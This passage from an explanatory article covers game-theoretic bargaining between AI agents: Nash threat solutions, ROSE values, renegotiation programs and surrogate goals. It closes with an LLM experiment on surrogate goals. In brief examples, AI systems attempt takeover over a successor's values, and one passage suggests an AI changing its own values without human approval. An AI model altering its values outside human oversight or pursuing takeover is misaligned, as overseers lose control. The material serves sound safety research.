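| Both keep up their courtesies | (3, 1) | (6, 4) |
| Only A withdraws | (2, −1) | (6.5, 3.5) |
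| Only B withdraws | (1, 0) | (5.5, 4.5) |
| Both withdraw | (0, 0) | (5, 5) |

B gets a better deal by threatening to withdraw, whatever A does. The threat raises B's payoff from 4 to 4.5 if A keeps up its courtesies, and from 3.5 to 5 if A withdraws. Since B will make the threat, A is better off keeping up its courtesies, which gives it 5.5, than withdrawing, which gives it 5. The threat point is therefore (1, 0), and the agents agree on a lottery that selects P with probability 5/8 instead of 3/4.

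B gains from its threat because withdrawing would take two points from A and only one from B. If A answered with the same threat, it would lower its own fallback by a point and leave B's unchanged. A would have gained from making the threat only if B had not made it.

Threatening to withdraw if the talks fail gains B half a point if they succeed, but B would rather not carry out the threat, since withdrawing would leave it with 0 instead of 1. If the talks are equally likely to fail with or without the threat, the threat is worthwhile as long as that probability is below one in three. If the talks would be certain to succeed without the threat, a one-in-nine chance that the threat makes them fail is enough to cancel the gain. The threat also gains B nothing if A is a strong enough bargainer to claim two thirds of any joint gain, because A would then get 7 with or without the threat.

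The players bargain over a deal that helps both, but their interests in the first stage are directly opposed, because any change in the threats that improves the deal for A makes it worse for B. Binmore and colleagues point out that this makes the first stage much like a zero-sum game. Each player has a fallback that guarantees it a minimum payoff in the final deal, and all equilibria lead to the same agreement. In this example, A can guarantee itself 5.5 by keeping up its courtesies, and B can guarantee itself 4.5 by threatening to withdraw. Treutlein notes that the threat point may not be unique when there are more than two players.

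Nash also derived this result from general conditions. Treutlein lists two that he added to those behind the original product rule:

1. Taking options away from a player never raises that player's payoff.
2. It is always possible to narrow both players down to a single fallback each without raising a given player's payoff.

In the example, removing A's option to withdraw cannot raise A's payoff, and B's options can then be narrowed to a single fallback in a way that does not raise it either. A now gets 6 or 5.5, depending on B's fallback, so it must get at least 5.5 in the full game. The same argument, starting with B limited to withdrawing, shows that B must get at least 4.5. These minimums add up to 10, so the deal must be (5.5, 4.5).

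### Threats when the players can pay each other

Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten also proposed solutions to games with threats. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, point out that these solutions coincide with Nash's when players can make side payments in money. Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, develop the shared solution into the "cooperative-competitive" or coco value. It applies when utility is transferable, meaning that a payment lowers the payer's utility by exactly as much as it raises the recipient's.

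Computing the coco value starts with splitting each outcome's payoffs, (x, y), into a cooperative part and a competitive part that add up to the original payoffs. In the cooperative part, each player gets the average, (x + y)/2. In the competitive part, player 1 gets (x − y)/2 and player 2 gets (y − x)/2. Each player's coco value is the highest payoff from the cooperative part plus that player's payoff from playing the competitive part as a zero-sum game.

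Suppose A and B could pay each other but had no protocol to adopt. The cooperative part of the coco value is 2 each, half the total they get when both keep up all their courtesies. A's competitive payoffs, in the order of the table, are 1, 1.5, 0.5 and 0. A can guarantee itself 0.5 by keeping up its courtesies, and B can limit A to 0.5 by withdrawing its own. The coco value is therefore (2.5, 1.5). In practice, both agents would keep up their courtesies, for payoffs of (3, 1), and A would pay B 0.5 not to withdraw. If they can also adopt a protocol worth 10 in total, the cooperative part rises to 5 each and the result is (5.5, 4.5), as in Nash's model.

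*Cooperative strategic games* (2021) defines a value that equals the coco value for two players, even when they have private information. It traces its key idea to Nash's 1953 paper.

### A deal worse than no talks

A threat can leave its target worse off than if the players had never negotiated. Treutlein gives an example in which player 1 chooses a row and player 2 chooses a column.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
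|---|---|---|---|
| Top | (4, 4) | (2, 5) | (−4, 2) |
| Bottom | (5, 2) | (3, 3) | (−3, 2) |

Player 1 always does better with Bottom, and player 2's best reply to Bottom is Middle. The only Nash equilibrium therefore gives each player 3. With that equilibrium as the fallback, Nash's bargaining solution gives each player 4.

If the players can choose their fallbacks as threats, player 2 threatens to play Right, which would give player 2 one point less than Middle and player 1 six points less. Player 1 can do no better than stay with Bottom, so the threat point is (−3, 2). The resulting deal is a lottery between (4, 4) and (2, 5), with a 75% chance of (2, 5), worth (2.5, 4.75) on average. Player 1 gets 5.5 points more than at the threat point, but less than the 3 points it would have received by playing the base game.

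Side payments make matters worse for player 1. Under the coco value, the players choose Top and Left, which gives them 4 points each and the highest possible total of 8. Because of player 2's threat, player 1 then transfers 2.5 of its points to player 2, so the final payoffs are (1.5, 6.5).

The agents in Treutlein's large universe never communicate. They could hold beliefs that make the threat-based deal the best choice for each of them, for example if departing from the deal would be evidence that the other side would carry out its threat. But no agent there makes an explicit threat, so Treutlein finds it plausible that threats matter even less than in ordinary bargaining.

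### Would the threatener follow through?

B's threat works only if A believes it. Once the talks have failed, B gets 1 by keeping up its courtesies and 0 by withdrawing them, so it has good reason to back down. Nash avoids this problem by assuming that the first-stage choices are binding. Binmore and colleagues warn that his conclusions are meaningful only for binding threats. They also cite the economist Thomas Schelling, who gave many examples of how hard genuine commitment is in real bargaining. Treutlein adds that the threat point may be the wrong concept for people who cannot credibly commit.

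Software may make commitment easier, since an agent can show the other side the code that will run if the talks fail. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions another method, carrying out part of the threat. For example, B might withdraw one courtesy as the talks begin. The paper also describes a possible advantage of being easy to predict. If an advanced AI system can predict a person but the person cannot predict the system, only the person can make commitments the other side can verify, which works much like moving first.

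Agents that can commit to a threat may choose not to. Mao (1993), in *Commitments to Threat Strategies in Nash Bargaining*, studied three extensions of Nash's model in which each player decides whether to commit to its threat. With two players, all three extensions give essentially the same result as Nash's model. With three players, Nash's result always holds in only one extension, and in the other two Mao found a case in which some players choose not to commit.

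The example of A and B shows why voluntary commitment can be enough with two players. If neither commits, both will keep up their courtesies after a failure, because that is the base game's only equilibrium, and the deal is (6, 4). B does better by committing to withdraw. A has no useful commitment, because if it alone committed to withdraw, B's best response after a failure would be to withdraw too, and the deal would be (5, 5). So B commits, A doesn't need to, and they reach Nash's (5.5, 4.5). However, Mao's result is about whether agents are willing to commit, and agents with no way to bind themselves still cannot make the threat credible.

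### Threats during a long dispute

In repeated play, an agent can instead carry out its threat while the talks continue. A then sees B withdraw its courtesies every day and does not have to guess what B would do later. The difficulty is that agents who bargain while they play can reach many different agreements, as Busch and Wen showed.

Abreu and Pearce narrow down the possible outcomes by giving each player a small chance of stubbornly following a fixed plan. An ordinary player can pretend to be stubborn and wait for the other to give in. They assume that at least one possible stubborn type on each side demands its share under Nash's threat solution and carries out the threat Nash recommends until it gets that share. As the chance of real stubbornness approaches zero, the payoffs in every equilibrium approach those of Nash's threat solution.

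The mechanism is a war of attrition. Suppose A demands 6, leaving 4 for B, while B demands 4.5, leaving 5.5 for A. Each day A holds out, it gives up the difference between the 5.5 on offer and what it gets during the dispute, in the hope that B will concede the remaining half point. A will wait only if B is likely enough to concede soon, and the more A loses by waiting, the higher B's rate of concession must be. But if an ordinary B would concede quickly, a B that holds out will soon look truly stubborn. The player with the higher rate of concession therefore builds a reputation for stubbornness faster. When the initial chance of stubbornness is tiny, the other player almost always gives in at the start.

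Abreu and Pearce's formula gives the following rates, as multiples of the interest rate.

| A demands | B demands | B's conduct during the dispute | A's concession rate | B's concession rate | Who has the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.5 | Keeps up courtesies | 6 | 5 | A |
| 6 | 4.5 | Withdraws | 8 | 9 | B |
| 5.5 | 5 | Withdraws | 9 | 8 | A |

Withdrawing the courtesies gives B the advantage, because it increases A's losses from waiting more than B's. But B keeps that advantage only if it limits its demand. If B asks for 5 while A asks for the 5.5 that Nash's solution gives it, A has the advantage again. Asking for more weakens an agent's position because the agent has to wait longer for the other side to give in.

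In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) also give Nash's two-stage game a firmer basis by developing a suggestion he made but did not pursue. They consider enforcing threats much less of a problem in repeated play than in the original model, though their repeated setting still requires enforceable contracts. The 2007 result also depends on each side thinking the other might be stubborn in a particular way, which seems plausible for software whose developer could have fixed its demands in advance.

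### Rewarding harm, and refusing to give in

If threats work, agents have a reason to invent new ways to hurt each other. Under the coco value, a player that acquires a costless way to do $1,000 of harm can demand up to $500 for not using it. Suppose B learns to jam A's jobs, which would take two points a day from A and none from B. By threatening to jam A's jobs as well as withdraw, B moves the disagreement point from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) and the deal from (5.5, 4.5) to (4.5, 5.5). A can recover the lost point by learning to do the same to B, which makes the disagreement point (−1, −2). The deal is then back at (5.5, 4.5), but each agent has put effort into a way to harm the other, and a failure to agree would now be much worse for both.

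A could instead refuse to let threats affect what it accepts. Treutlein thinks it reasonable to assume that rational agents should not give in to such coercion. If so, they should not measure the gains from a deal against a threatened outcome. If B knows that A will insist on 6 regardless, B gains nothing by threatening and loses a point by following through. An agent might also limit the damage by adopting a surrogate goal, an extra goal meant to be the target of threats in place of what the agent really cares about.

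Refusing is risky if B has already bound itself. A would insist on 6 and B on 4.5, which add up to more than the 10 points available, so the talks would fail and A would get 1. The agents may also disagree about who is threatening whom. In Chicken, each driver can regard the other's refusal to swerve as a threat and resolve to ignore it, and if both do, they crash.

Critics also reject Nash's condition that losing options never helps a player. The driver without a steering wheel is a counterexample, because other drivers give way. Similarly, A might reasonably accept 5.5 from a partner whose software could not continue its courtesies after a failure. That does not mean A should accept 5.5 from a partner that could continue them but threatens not to. The proof that B must get at least 4.5 does not distinguish between the two cases.

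Threats can be defended against this criticism by evaluating policies, which are plans chosen in advance for what to do in every situation. Although withdrawing only hurts B once the talks have failed, a policy of withdrawing after a failure gets B a better deal whenever A responds to it. An agent that chooses whole policies and keeps to them might therefore carry out the threat. Similarly, a driver with a working steering wheel can adopt a policy of never swerving and end up in the same position as a driver without one. On this view, Nash's condition does not rest on an absurd comparison.

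The defense is sound but incomplete, because A can also choose a policy, including one of ignoring threats. Judging policies in advance does not determine which side must adapt to the other's policy.

### Equilibrium fallbacks

A bargaining rule could remove the reward for threats instead of relying on each agent to resist them. Treutlein considers the work of Diffractor, a pseudonymous writer, on threat-resistant bargaining particularly relevant. Diffractor first proposes requiring the fallbacks to form an equilibrium of the base game, so that neither side would want to abandon its fallback if the talks failed. The agents then divide the remaining gain equally.

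In the example, this rules out B's threat. A would keep up its courtesies whatever B did, and B would respond by keeping up its own. The fallback is (3, 1) and the deal is (6, 4). In Treutlein's game, the fallback is (3, 3) and the deal is (4, 4).

The proposal uses correlated equilibria, which are more general than Nash equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, each player receives a recommended action based on a shared random signal, and no player can gain by ignoring its recommendation if the others follow theirs. When A and B must choose each morning whether to rush or wait, they could toss a coin to decide who rushes. The agent told to wait would get 2 by waiting and 0 by rushing, and the agent told to rush would get 6 by rushing and 3 by waiting. Each averages 4 if they follow the coin, compared with 2.4 if they randomize independently. Correlated equilibria are also easier to compute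 than Nash equilibria, and choosing among them at random produces another correlated equilibrium.

Diffractor acknowledges two large problems. The first is that a game can have many correlated equilibria, with no principled way to choose among them. The agents could then argue about the fallback instead of the protocol, as in the rush-or-wait game.

The other problem arises with more than two players. A group's gains are commonly divided using the Shapley value, which gives each player the average amount it adds when members join the group one at a time in random order. Calculating it requires a value for every possible subgroup, and that value depends on what everyone outside the subgroup does. Outsiders might act as a team or as individuals, and each case may have several equilibria.

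Equilibrium fallbacks can also change abruptly when payoffs change slightly. Suppose B would get 0.99 by withdrawing while A keeps up its courtesies, just less than the 1 it gets by keeping up its own. B would not withdraw, and the deal would be (6, 4). If withdrawing were worth 1.01 instead, B would withdraw, the fallback would be (1, 1.01), and B's share would jump from 4 to about 5. An agent could gain almost a full point by slightly changing its preferences, or by misreporting them, before the talks.

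Another option is to use what agents actually do after talks fail as the fallback. This would discount threats that nobody carries out, but talks would have to fail at least occasionally, because otherwise there would be no such behavior to observe.

### The ROSE value

Diffractor's later proposal, the ROSE value, avoids the abrupt changes. The name stands for "random-order surplus extraction". For two players who can pay each other, it works as follows:

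1. One player goes first and commits to an action. It assumes that the other will simply do what is best for itself in response.
2. The first player pays the other just enough to choose the response with the highest total payoff instead. What remains of that total is the amount the first player can extract, and it picks the action that makes this amount largest.
3. The other player then proposes the best joint outcome overall, guarantees the first player the amount it could have extracted, and keeps the rest.
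4. Each player's ROSE value is its average payoff over the two possible orders.

The same reasoning applies to the courtesies alone, without a protocol. If A goes first and keeps up its courtesies, the best total is 4 and B could get 1 by itself, so A can extract 3. If A withdrew them, it could extract only 1. If B goes first and keeps up its courtesies, the best total is again 4, but A could get 3 by itself, so B can extract 1. If B withdrew them, the best total would fall to 1, all of which A could get by itself, so B could extract nothing. The ROSE value is therefore (3, 1), and A does not have to pay B not to withdraw.

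| Rule, with side payments | Courtesies only | Treutlein's game |
|---|---|---|
| Coco value | (2.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 6.5) |
| Equilibrium fallback | (3, 1) | (4, 4) |
| ROSE value | (3, 1) | (4, 4) |

The ability to jam A's jobs would not help B here either. Jamming lowers the best total and what A could get alone by two points each, so B can still extract the same amount. Under the coco value, the same ability would raise B's payoff from 1.5 to 2.5.

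When players cannot pay each other and bargain over a fixed set of agreements, ROSE uses the disagreement point only to limit what each player can hope for. For lotteries between P and Q, it gives (5, 5) whether the fallback is (3, 1) or (0, 0), because each player can hope for 7 in both cases. Neither B's threat to withdraw nor A's better status quo changes the result. If the fallback is the default scheme, worth (2, 4), B would veto P, so A can hope for only 6 and the result is (4.5, 5.5). Some sets of agreements have several ROSE solutions, and the players then have to bargain over which one to use.

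ROSE's main weakness is that it protects only against harm that a player would inflict whatever the other side did. Diffractor admits that a conditional threat, which spares the other side if it cooperates, can still benefit the player who makes it. B's original threat is conditional, because B withdraws its courtesies only if the talks fail. Suppose side payments let the agents divide the 10 points in any way, and each agent's move consists of a proposed division and a fallback. If A goes first, it can claim all 10 points and threaten to withdraw if B refuses, which would leave B with at most 0. If B goes first, its threat would leave A with at most 1, so B can claim 9. Averaging over the two orders gives (5.5, 4.5), the same deal as in Nash's threat game.

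## Committing in advance to a default scheme

Before talks begin, the developers of A and B can decide what their agents will do if the talks fail. The timetable worth (2, 4) is one such default scheme, and it gives the same result whatever the agents demanded. Under other schemes, the agents start from the outcome that incompatible demands would have produced and look for a better one.

Communication standards for software agents contain simple default schemes. Under the 2025 versions of MCP, a client names a protocol version when it connects. If the server does not support that version, it replies with one it does support, and the client should disconnect if it cannot use that version. A2A 1.0 requires an agent to return an error when a request names an unsupported version. In Agora, a research protocol for language-model agents, agents that share no structured format for a task can fall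 back on ordinary language. These rules work because the choice of version or format matters little to either side, as long as both understand it. The MCP rule would be a poor way to choose between P and Q, because the server could answer any proposal with its own favorite, and the client would have to accept 3 points or disconnect.

### How a renegotiation program works

DiGiovanni and colleagues designed a default scheme for players whose demands turn out to be incompatible. Each player submits a renegotiation program, which has two parts. One is a default program, which is whatever the player would otherwise have submitted. The other is a renegotiation function, a rule that takes any outcome of the game and returns either an equally good outcome or one that is better for at least one player and worse for neither. The program reads the other player's program and then follows these steps:

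1. If the other program is not a renegotiation program, play the default program against it.
2. Otherwise, compute what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. Apply both players' renegotiation functions to that outcome.
4. If the functions return the same outcome, play this player's part in it.
5. If they return different outcomes, do what the default program would have done in step 2.

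Each program can read the other, so both reach the same result separately and then act on it. The players do not talk again, despite the name.

DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate this with the meeting problem described earlier, which they call the Scheduling Game. The payoffs are (3, 1) for slot 1, (1, 3) for slot 2 and (1, 1) for slot 3, and a mismatch gives both players 0. Each player's default program always chooses that player's favorite slot. Suppose both players add a renegotiation function that replaces any mismatch with slot 3 and leaves other outcomes unchanged. Each program computes that the defaults would clash, checks that both functions return slot 3, and chooses slot 3, so the players meet and each gets 1.

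Adding the same function to both programs is a safe Pareto improvement because it leaves no player worse off, whichever default programs they started with. Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed such improvements in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, for people who send representatives to play for them and cannot say how likely the representatives are to play in any particular way. For example, two countries on the brink of war over a territory could tell their representatives to hold a lottery for it. If each side's chance of winning the lottery equals its chance of winning the war, each can expect as much territory as it would from war, without the damage of fighting.

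### Would each player submit one?

Both players gain if both use the scheme, but each chooses a program alone and may worry that readiness to compromise will weaken its position. Suppose player 1 has settled on a default program and is deciding whether to turn it into a renegotiation program. Player 1 loses nothing by doing so. If player 2's program does not renegotiate, player 1's default program runs as it would have anyway. If both programs renegotiate but their functions return different outcomes, both players get the default result. If the functions agree, player 1 does at least as well as before.

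This comparison assumes that player 2's program treats the renegotiation program as it would have treated the default program inside it, which may not hold. Suppose player 1's default program always asks for slot 1, and player 2's program accepts slot 1 from an ordinary program but insists on slot 2 against any renegotiation program. Player 1 would get 3 with the default program alone and 0 with the renegotiation program.

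Player 2 would also lose a point by punishing player 1 in this way, and DiGiovanni and colleagues consider such punishment implausible. They prove that if the players are certain that nobody will punish renegotiation, each expects to do at least as well with a renegotiation program as without one. If the players also prefer to renegotiate when the expected payoffs are equal, they will all do so. The proof holds even if the players are wrong about each other's programs, which is important because mistaken beliefs led both players in the Scheduling Game to insist on their favorite slots.

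### Agreeing on an improvement

The scheme does nothing if the players want different improvements. If player 1's function replaces a mismatch with slot 1 and player 2's replaces it with slot 2, step 5 returns both players to the mismatch, because they have repeated their original dispute in their choice of functions. Oesterheld and Conitzer had already identified this difficulty, which they call the safe Pareto improvement (SPI) selection problem.

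DiGiovanni and colleagues ease the problem by letting each program announce a set of acceptable outcomes instead of a single one. If the two sets overlap, a selection rule picks an outcome from the overlap that no other outcome there improves on. Otherwise, the default result stands.

A player can then hold out for its favorite slot without ruling out everything else. In the table, a "broad" set contains the player's favorite slot and every outcome that gives neither player more than that slot does.

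| Player 1 accepts | Player 2 accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 only | Slot 2 only | No meeting, (0, 0) |
| Broad set around slot 1 | Broad set around slot 2 | Slot 3, (1, 1) |
| Broad set around slot 1 | Broad set around slot 2, plus slot 1 | Slot 1, (3, 1) |

The broad set earns player 1 a point against a stubborn partner and still earns it 3 against an accommodating one.

The players now need a common selection rule. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that they have no reason to fight over which one, because a player who dislikes a rule can compensate by changing which outcomes it accepts. For example, if a rule tends to favor player 1, player 2 can accept fewer of the outcomes that player 1 likes.

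Fixed sets can still hurt a player. Suppose the two players' sets share only one outcome, a coin toss between slot 1 and no meeting, worth (1.5, 0.5), and player 2's set also contains slot 3. If player 1 adds slot 3 to its set, the sets share two outcomes. Neither is better for both players, so the rule may pick slot 3, which gives player 1 a payoff of 1 instead of 1.5. Adding slot 3 would have raised player 1's payoff from 0 to 1 against a partner whose set contains slot 3 but would not otherwise overlap with player 1's.

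The solution is to make the sets conditional. A program can read how the other program chooses its set and add slot 3 only where this helps.

### The guaranteed minimum

DiGiovanni and colleagues use conditional sets to put a lower bound on each player's payoff. This bound, the Pareto meet minimum, is the list of each player's worst payoff among all the efficient outcomes. In the Scheduling Game, the efficient outcomes are slot 1, slot 2 and the lotteries between them. The worst payoff either player gets from these is 1, so the Pareto meet minimum is (1, 1), the same payoffs as slot 3. Each player therefore gets at least what it would have got by accepting the other's favorite slot.

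The proof starts with whatever program a player was going to submit and adds every outcome that meets two conditions to that program's set. The other player must get exactly what it would have got under the original program, or its guaranteed minimum if that is higher. The player itself must get at least what it would have got under the original program, and at least its own guaranteed minimum.

After a mismatch in the Scheduling Game, player 1 adds every payoff pair from (1, 1) to (3, 1), and player 2 adds every pair from (1, 1) to (1, 3). The two additions share only (1, 1), so the players can get at least that. If they would otherwise have settled on the coin toss worth (1.5, 0.5), the additions share only (1.5, 1), and player 1 gets 1.5 rather than 1.

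Neither player loses by adding these outcomes to its set, because each one is at least as good for both players as the outcome they would otherwise have reached. This assumes that the other player does not respond by narrowing its own set, and that adding such outcomes cannot make the selection rule pick something worse for either player.

A more generous addition would not be safe. Suppose player 2 was willing to accept slot 1, and player 1 offers to accept a fair lottery between slots 1 and 2, worth (2, 2). Player 2 now has a reason to stop accepting slot 1 and hold out for the lottery, which would leave player 1 a point worse off. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* gives this as the reason for stopping at the minimum. An offer does not reward the other side for bargaining harder if it gives that side no more than it would get by conceding everything.

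For A and B, the Pareto meet minimum is (3, 3), since each gets 3 from the protocol it likes less. An agent whose default payoff is already higher keeps that payoff.

| Result of the default programs | Payoffs (A, B) | Minimum after renegotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Both defect | (0, 0) | (3, 3) |
| Both carry on as before | (3, 1) | (3, 3) |
| Both follow the timetable | (2, 4) | (3, 4) |

The scheme helps most where failure is most destructive. If the agents would otherwise defect, it saves at least 6 of the 10 points, though the other 4 may still be lost. The agents could reach (3, 3) with a lottery that selects P 30% of the time, Q 30% of the time and mutual defection the remaining 40%. Removing the chance of defection would mean deciding who gets the remaining 4 points, which is what they could not agree on.

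More rounds of renegotiation do not reliably solve this. Suppose the players of the Scheduling Game renegotiate repeatedly and must make some improvement in every round. Each player may expect the other to concede almost everything by the last round, and so expect to end up with, say, 2.9 out of a possible 3. Its best response is to concede as little as possible each round and wait. If both players reason this way, they finish barely above (1, 1). DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that this can happen with any number of rounds, so raising their guarantee would require stronger assumptions.

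The assumptions are already demanding. The players must know each other's payoffs, submit their programs at the same time, and be able to read each other's code exactly. They must choose a larger set of acceptable outcomes over a smaller one when both give the same expected payoff. Above all, each must be certain that the other will not punish it for making the extra offer. The other program may respond by accepting more of the added outcomes, but it must still accept everything it would have accepted otherwise.

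### A flaw in the argument about punishment

DiGiovanni and colleagues defended this last assumption by arguing that the added outcomes give the other player no reason to bargain harder, because none of them benefits that player at the expense of the one who offers them. The researcher Lukas Finnveden found a gap in this defense. The program makes its extra offer to any partner that uses the same kind of renegotiation program, however hard that partner bargains, so bargaining harder becomes less risky.

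Suppose player 2 in the Scheduling Game can accept the fair lottery, worth 2 to each player, or hold out for slot 2, worth 3 to itself. Player 1 gives in with probability q. Without the extra offer, a failed demand leaves player 2 with nothing, so holding out is worth 3q, which beats the lottery only if q is above 2/3. With the extra offer, a failed demand still gets player 2 slot 3, worth 1, so holding out is worth 1 + 2q, which beats the lottery if q is above 1/2. If q is 0.6, the offer leads player 2 to hold out, and player 1 gets 1 instead of the 2 from the lottery.

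The theorem still follows from its assumptions, but Finnveden's point removes much of the reason to believe one of them. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), accepts the objection and says the algorithm should be reworked. The proposed repair is to give a partner the extra offer only if the offer does not make the partner bargain harder. A player 2 that held out for slot 2 would then risk getting nothing again, and holding out would once more require q to be above 2/3.

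DiGiovanni thought the repair looked straightforward but had not yet confirmed that it works formally. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page listed no revised version of the paper in November 2026, so the repair appears to be unfinished. For now, the guarantee is best treated as a plausible conjecture about how agents would choose to bargain.

The repair would also depend more on reading the other program. To decide whether player 2 is bargaining harder because of the offer, player 1's program has to work out what player 2's program would have accepted without the offer. It can do this in a program game, where each side can run the other's code on any input. This would be much harder with a language model whose developer can show only its weights or its past behavior.

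A second objection is that some partners may refuse to renegotiate. They may not examine another agent's program closely, either because they cannot or because they fear that using detailed information would let others exploit them. Such a partner might demand more from any agent known to renegotiate. A conditional offer would not deter it, because it was not planning to accept the offer.

### Keeping demands the same

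An agent may also demand more because it expects the default scheme to make failed talks less harmful, just as people with insurance sometimes take more risks. If both sides demand more, talks will fail more often, which could cancel some of the scheme's benefit.

The scheme can also shift the split between A and B. If they would otherwise fall back on the status quo of (3, 1), Nash's formula gives A 6 points. If they adopt a scheme that guarantees (3, 3) and treat that as their disagreement point, A's share drops to 5. A gets 3 if negotiation fails in either case, so the scheme lowers its share without giving it any more protection against failure. If the fallback would otherwise be the timetable, replacing (2, 4) with (3, 4) raises A's share from 4 to 4.5, and B has reason to object instead.

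Renegotiation programs avoid this by keeping the default program's demands. DiGiovanni gives the example of two AI systems negotiating over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands half the influence, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Their renegotiation programs make the same demands, but if the demands clash, both propose that each side attempt a takeover without the device. The result is still a conflict, but neither side has had to concede anything or accept the other's idea of a fair deal.

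Keeping demands fixed inside the program is not enough if the developer started with a more aggressive default program. DiGiovanni distinguishes two standards that an agent might have to meet before others will join its scheme. Participation independence requires the agent to make the same demands it would have made if its partner had not joined. Foreknowledge independence requires it to make the same demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that its partner would not join.

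An agent can meet the first standard but fail the second. Suppose it would demand 50% if it expected its partner to refuse to join, but it expects the partner to join and so decides to demand 60% whatever happens. Because the demand is fixed, the partner gains nothing by refusing. But if the partner cannot or will not renegotiate, the higher demand makes a damaging conflict more likely.

Players who submit their programs simultaneously automatically meet the first standard, because neither can adjust its program to the other's choice. It is still unclear whether they also need to meet the second. The case where one side commits first is also less settled. The older *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* mentions unpublished work in which renegotiation remains worthwhile under stronger assumptions about the players' beliefs, but DiGiovanni still lists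 this case as one to check, since an agent that moves first might influence what the other commits to.

### Surrogate goals

A renegotiation program improves the outcome only if the other side has one too. By contrast, a developer can give its own agent a surrogate goal, meant to draw threats toward something harmless, without asking the other side to build anything. According to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post.

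For example, B might threaten to withdraw its courtesies, even though it would lose one point by doing so. Suppose A's developer gives its agent an additional goal of preventing B from burning money. The agent weighs B burning one point's worth of money the same as losing B's courtesies.

B can then threaten to burn money instead. A's agent makes the same concession as before, and the deal is again (5.5, 4.5). The outcome differs only if the talks fail and B carries out the threat.

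| Threat that B carries out | A's developer gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw courtesies | 1 | 0 |
| Keep up courtesies and burn one point | 3 | 0 |

B does equally well with either threat, so it has no strong reason to switch. A's developer could give it one by making the agent respond just as strongly when B threatens to burn slightly less, such as 0.9 points instead of 1. B would then lose 0.1 points less if it had to carry out the threat. DiGiovanni notes that a larger reduction could compensate B for the risk that the agent does not really care about burned money.

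B still profits from making threats, so a surrogate goal does not discourage them. Its advantage over refusing to give in is that B has no reason to oppose it. A's developer also does not need to know how strong B's position is, whereas an offer to pay B to leave A alone would have to reflect what B could otherwise extract. But the surrogate goal has to be credible. If B suspects that the agent will ignore burned money, B will go back to threatening the courtesies.

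DiGiovanni argues that surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. An agent that already cares about burned money has a reason to keep its demands moderate, to avoid provoking the other side into burning any. If a developer fixes the demands before adding the goal, whoever sets the demands has nothing to lose from the redirected threats and may ask for too much.

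Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. If they strictly banned an AI system from changing its own values without human approval, it could not adopt a surrogate goal in an emergency when no human was available. Language models also may not work out such schemes for themselves. In DiGiovanni's experience, the models available in early 2026 were mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material. That evidence is anecdotal, and the Center on Long-Term Risk is building tests to measure the problem.

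### Surrogate goals in language-model agents

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to give language models the surrogate goal of preventing money from being burned. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4 and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to pay for a listing in its online directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumors about the restaurant, at a stated cost to itself. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn that much of its own money instead. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money to bake pineapple pizzas.

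The researchers sampled 20 decisions for each version of a scenario to estimate how often the model would give in. A method succeeded if the model gave in to the surrogate threat as often as the unmodified model gave in to the ordinary threat.

It was difficult to get sensible behavior for the models to copy. In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the task trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers rewrote the instructions until the models' decisions were more varied and they mostly ignored pointless threats. The experiment therefore tests how faithfully a model can carry over a response from one kind of threat to another, and provides little evidence of how it would respond to threats without such instructions.

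They compared four methods:

1. A prompt explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one.
2. Fine-tuning trained the model on examples in which the response to a surrogate threat matched the response to the ordinary one.
3. A three-step procedure asked the model whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, had it translate any such threat into an ordinary one, and then asked for a decision on the translated version.
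4. A variant of this procedure used a model fine-tuned for the translation step.

Each step of the three-step procedure ran in a separate conversation with the model, so the prompt for its decision contained only an ordinary threat and no mention of surrogate goals. If the first two steps worked perfectly, its response would have to be the same as to any ordinary threat. In a single conversation, the model might give in less often because its context would show that burning the money would not really hurt anyone.

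Fine-tuning reproduced the ordinary responses most closely, followed closely by the three-step procedure. The simple prompt did much worse. This ranking was the same for all the models tested. The fine-tuning results come only from GPT-3.5, which the researchers trained on 69 scenarios and tested on the other 32. It learned better from its own earlier responses than from those of the more capable GPT-4. GPT-3.5 also refused to translate many of the threats, so the three-step procedure produced usable results for only 55 of its 101 scenarios.

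A surrogate goal should affect only how the agent responds to threats. It should not lead the agent to protect banknotes from ordinary fires at its developer's expense. To check for this, Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 1,216 further scenarios in which the model could prevent money from burning but nobody was making a threat. The table shows roughly how much each method changed the probability that the model would step in.

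| Method | Change in probability |
|---|---|
| Three-step procedure | 1 to 5 percentage points |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | Just over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | About 9 points |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | More than 10 points |

The three-step procedure does best here because it leaves a request unchanged if the first step finds no surrogate threat. It also had almost no effect on scores in standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. With the simple prompt, Claude 3 Opus scored considerably worse on some of these tests, apparently because it refused more questions, while GPT-4's scores stayed about the same.

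The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones might follow a simple prompt more reliably. The experiment also had no second agent, which is a harder problem because whether a surrogate goal protects its owner depends on whether the other side believes in it and switches to the harmless threat. The researchers suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

In real disputes, the threatened party would also have options besides giving in or refusing. A business facing a negative advertising campaign could respond with positive advertising of its own, but there is no obvious equivalent response to a threat to burn money. A developer would have to decide what counts as treating the two threats alike before training an agent to do so.

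## When only some of the parties agree

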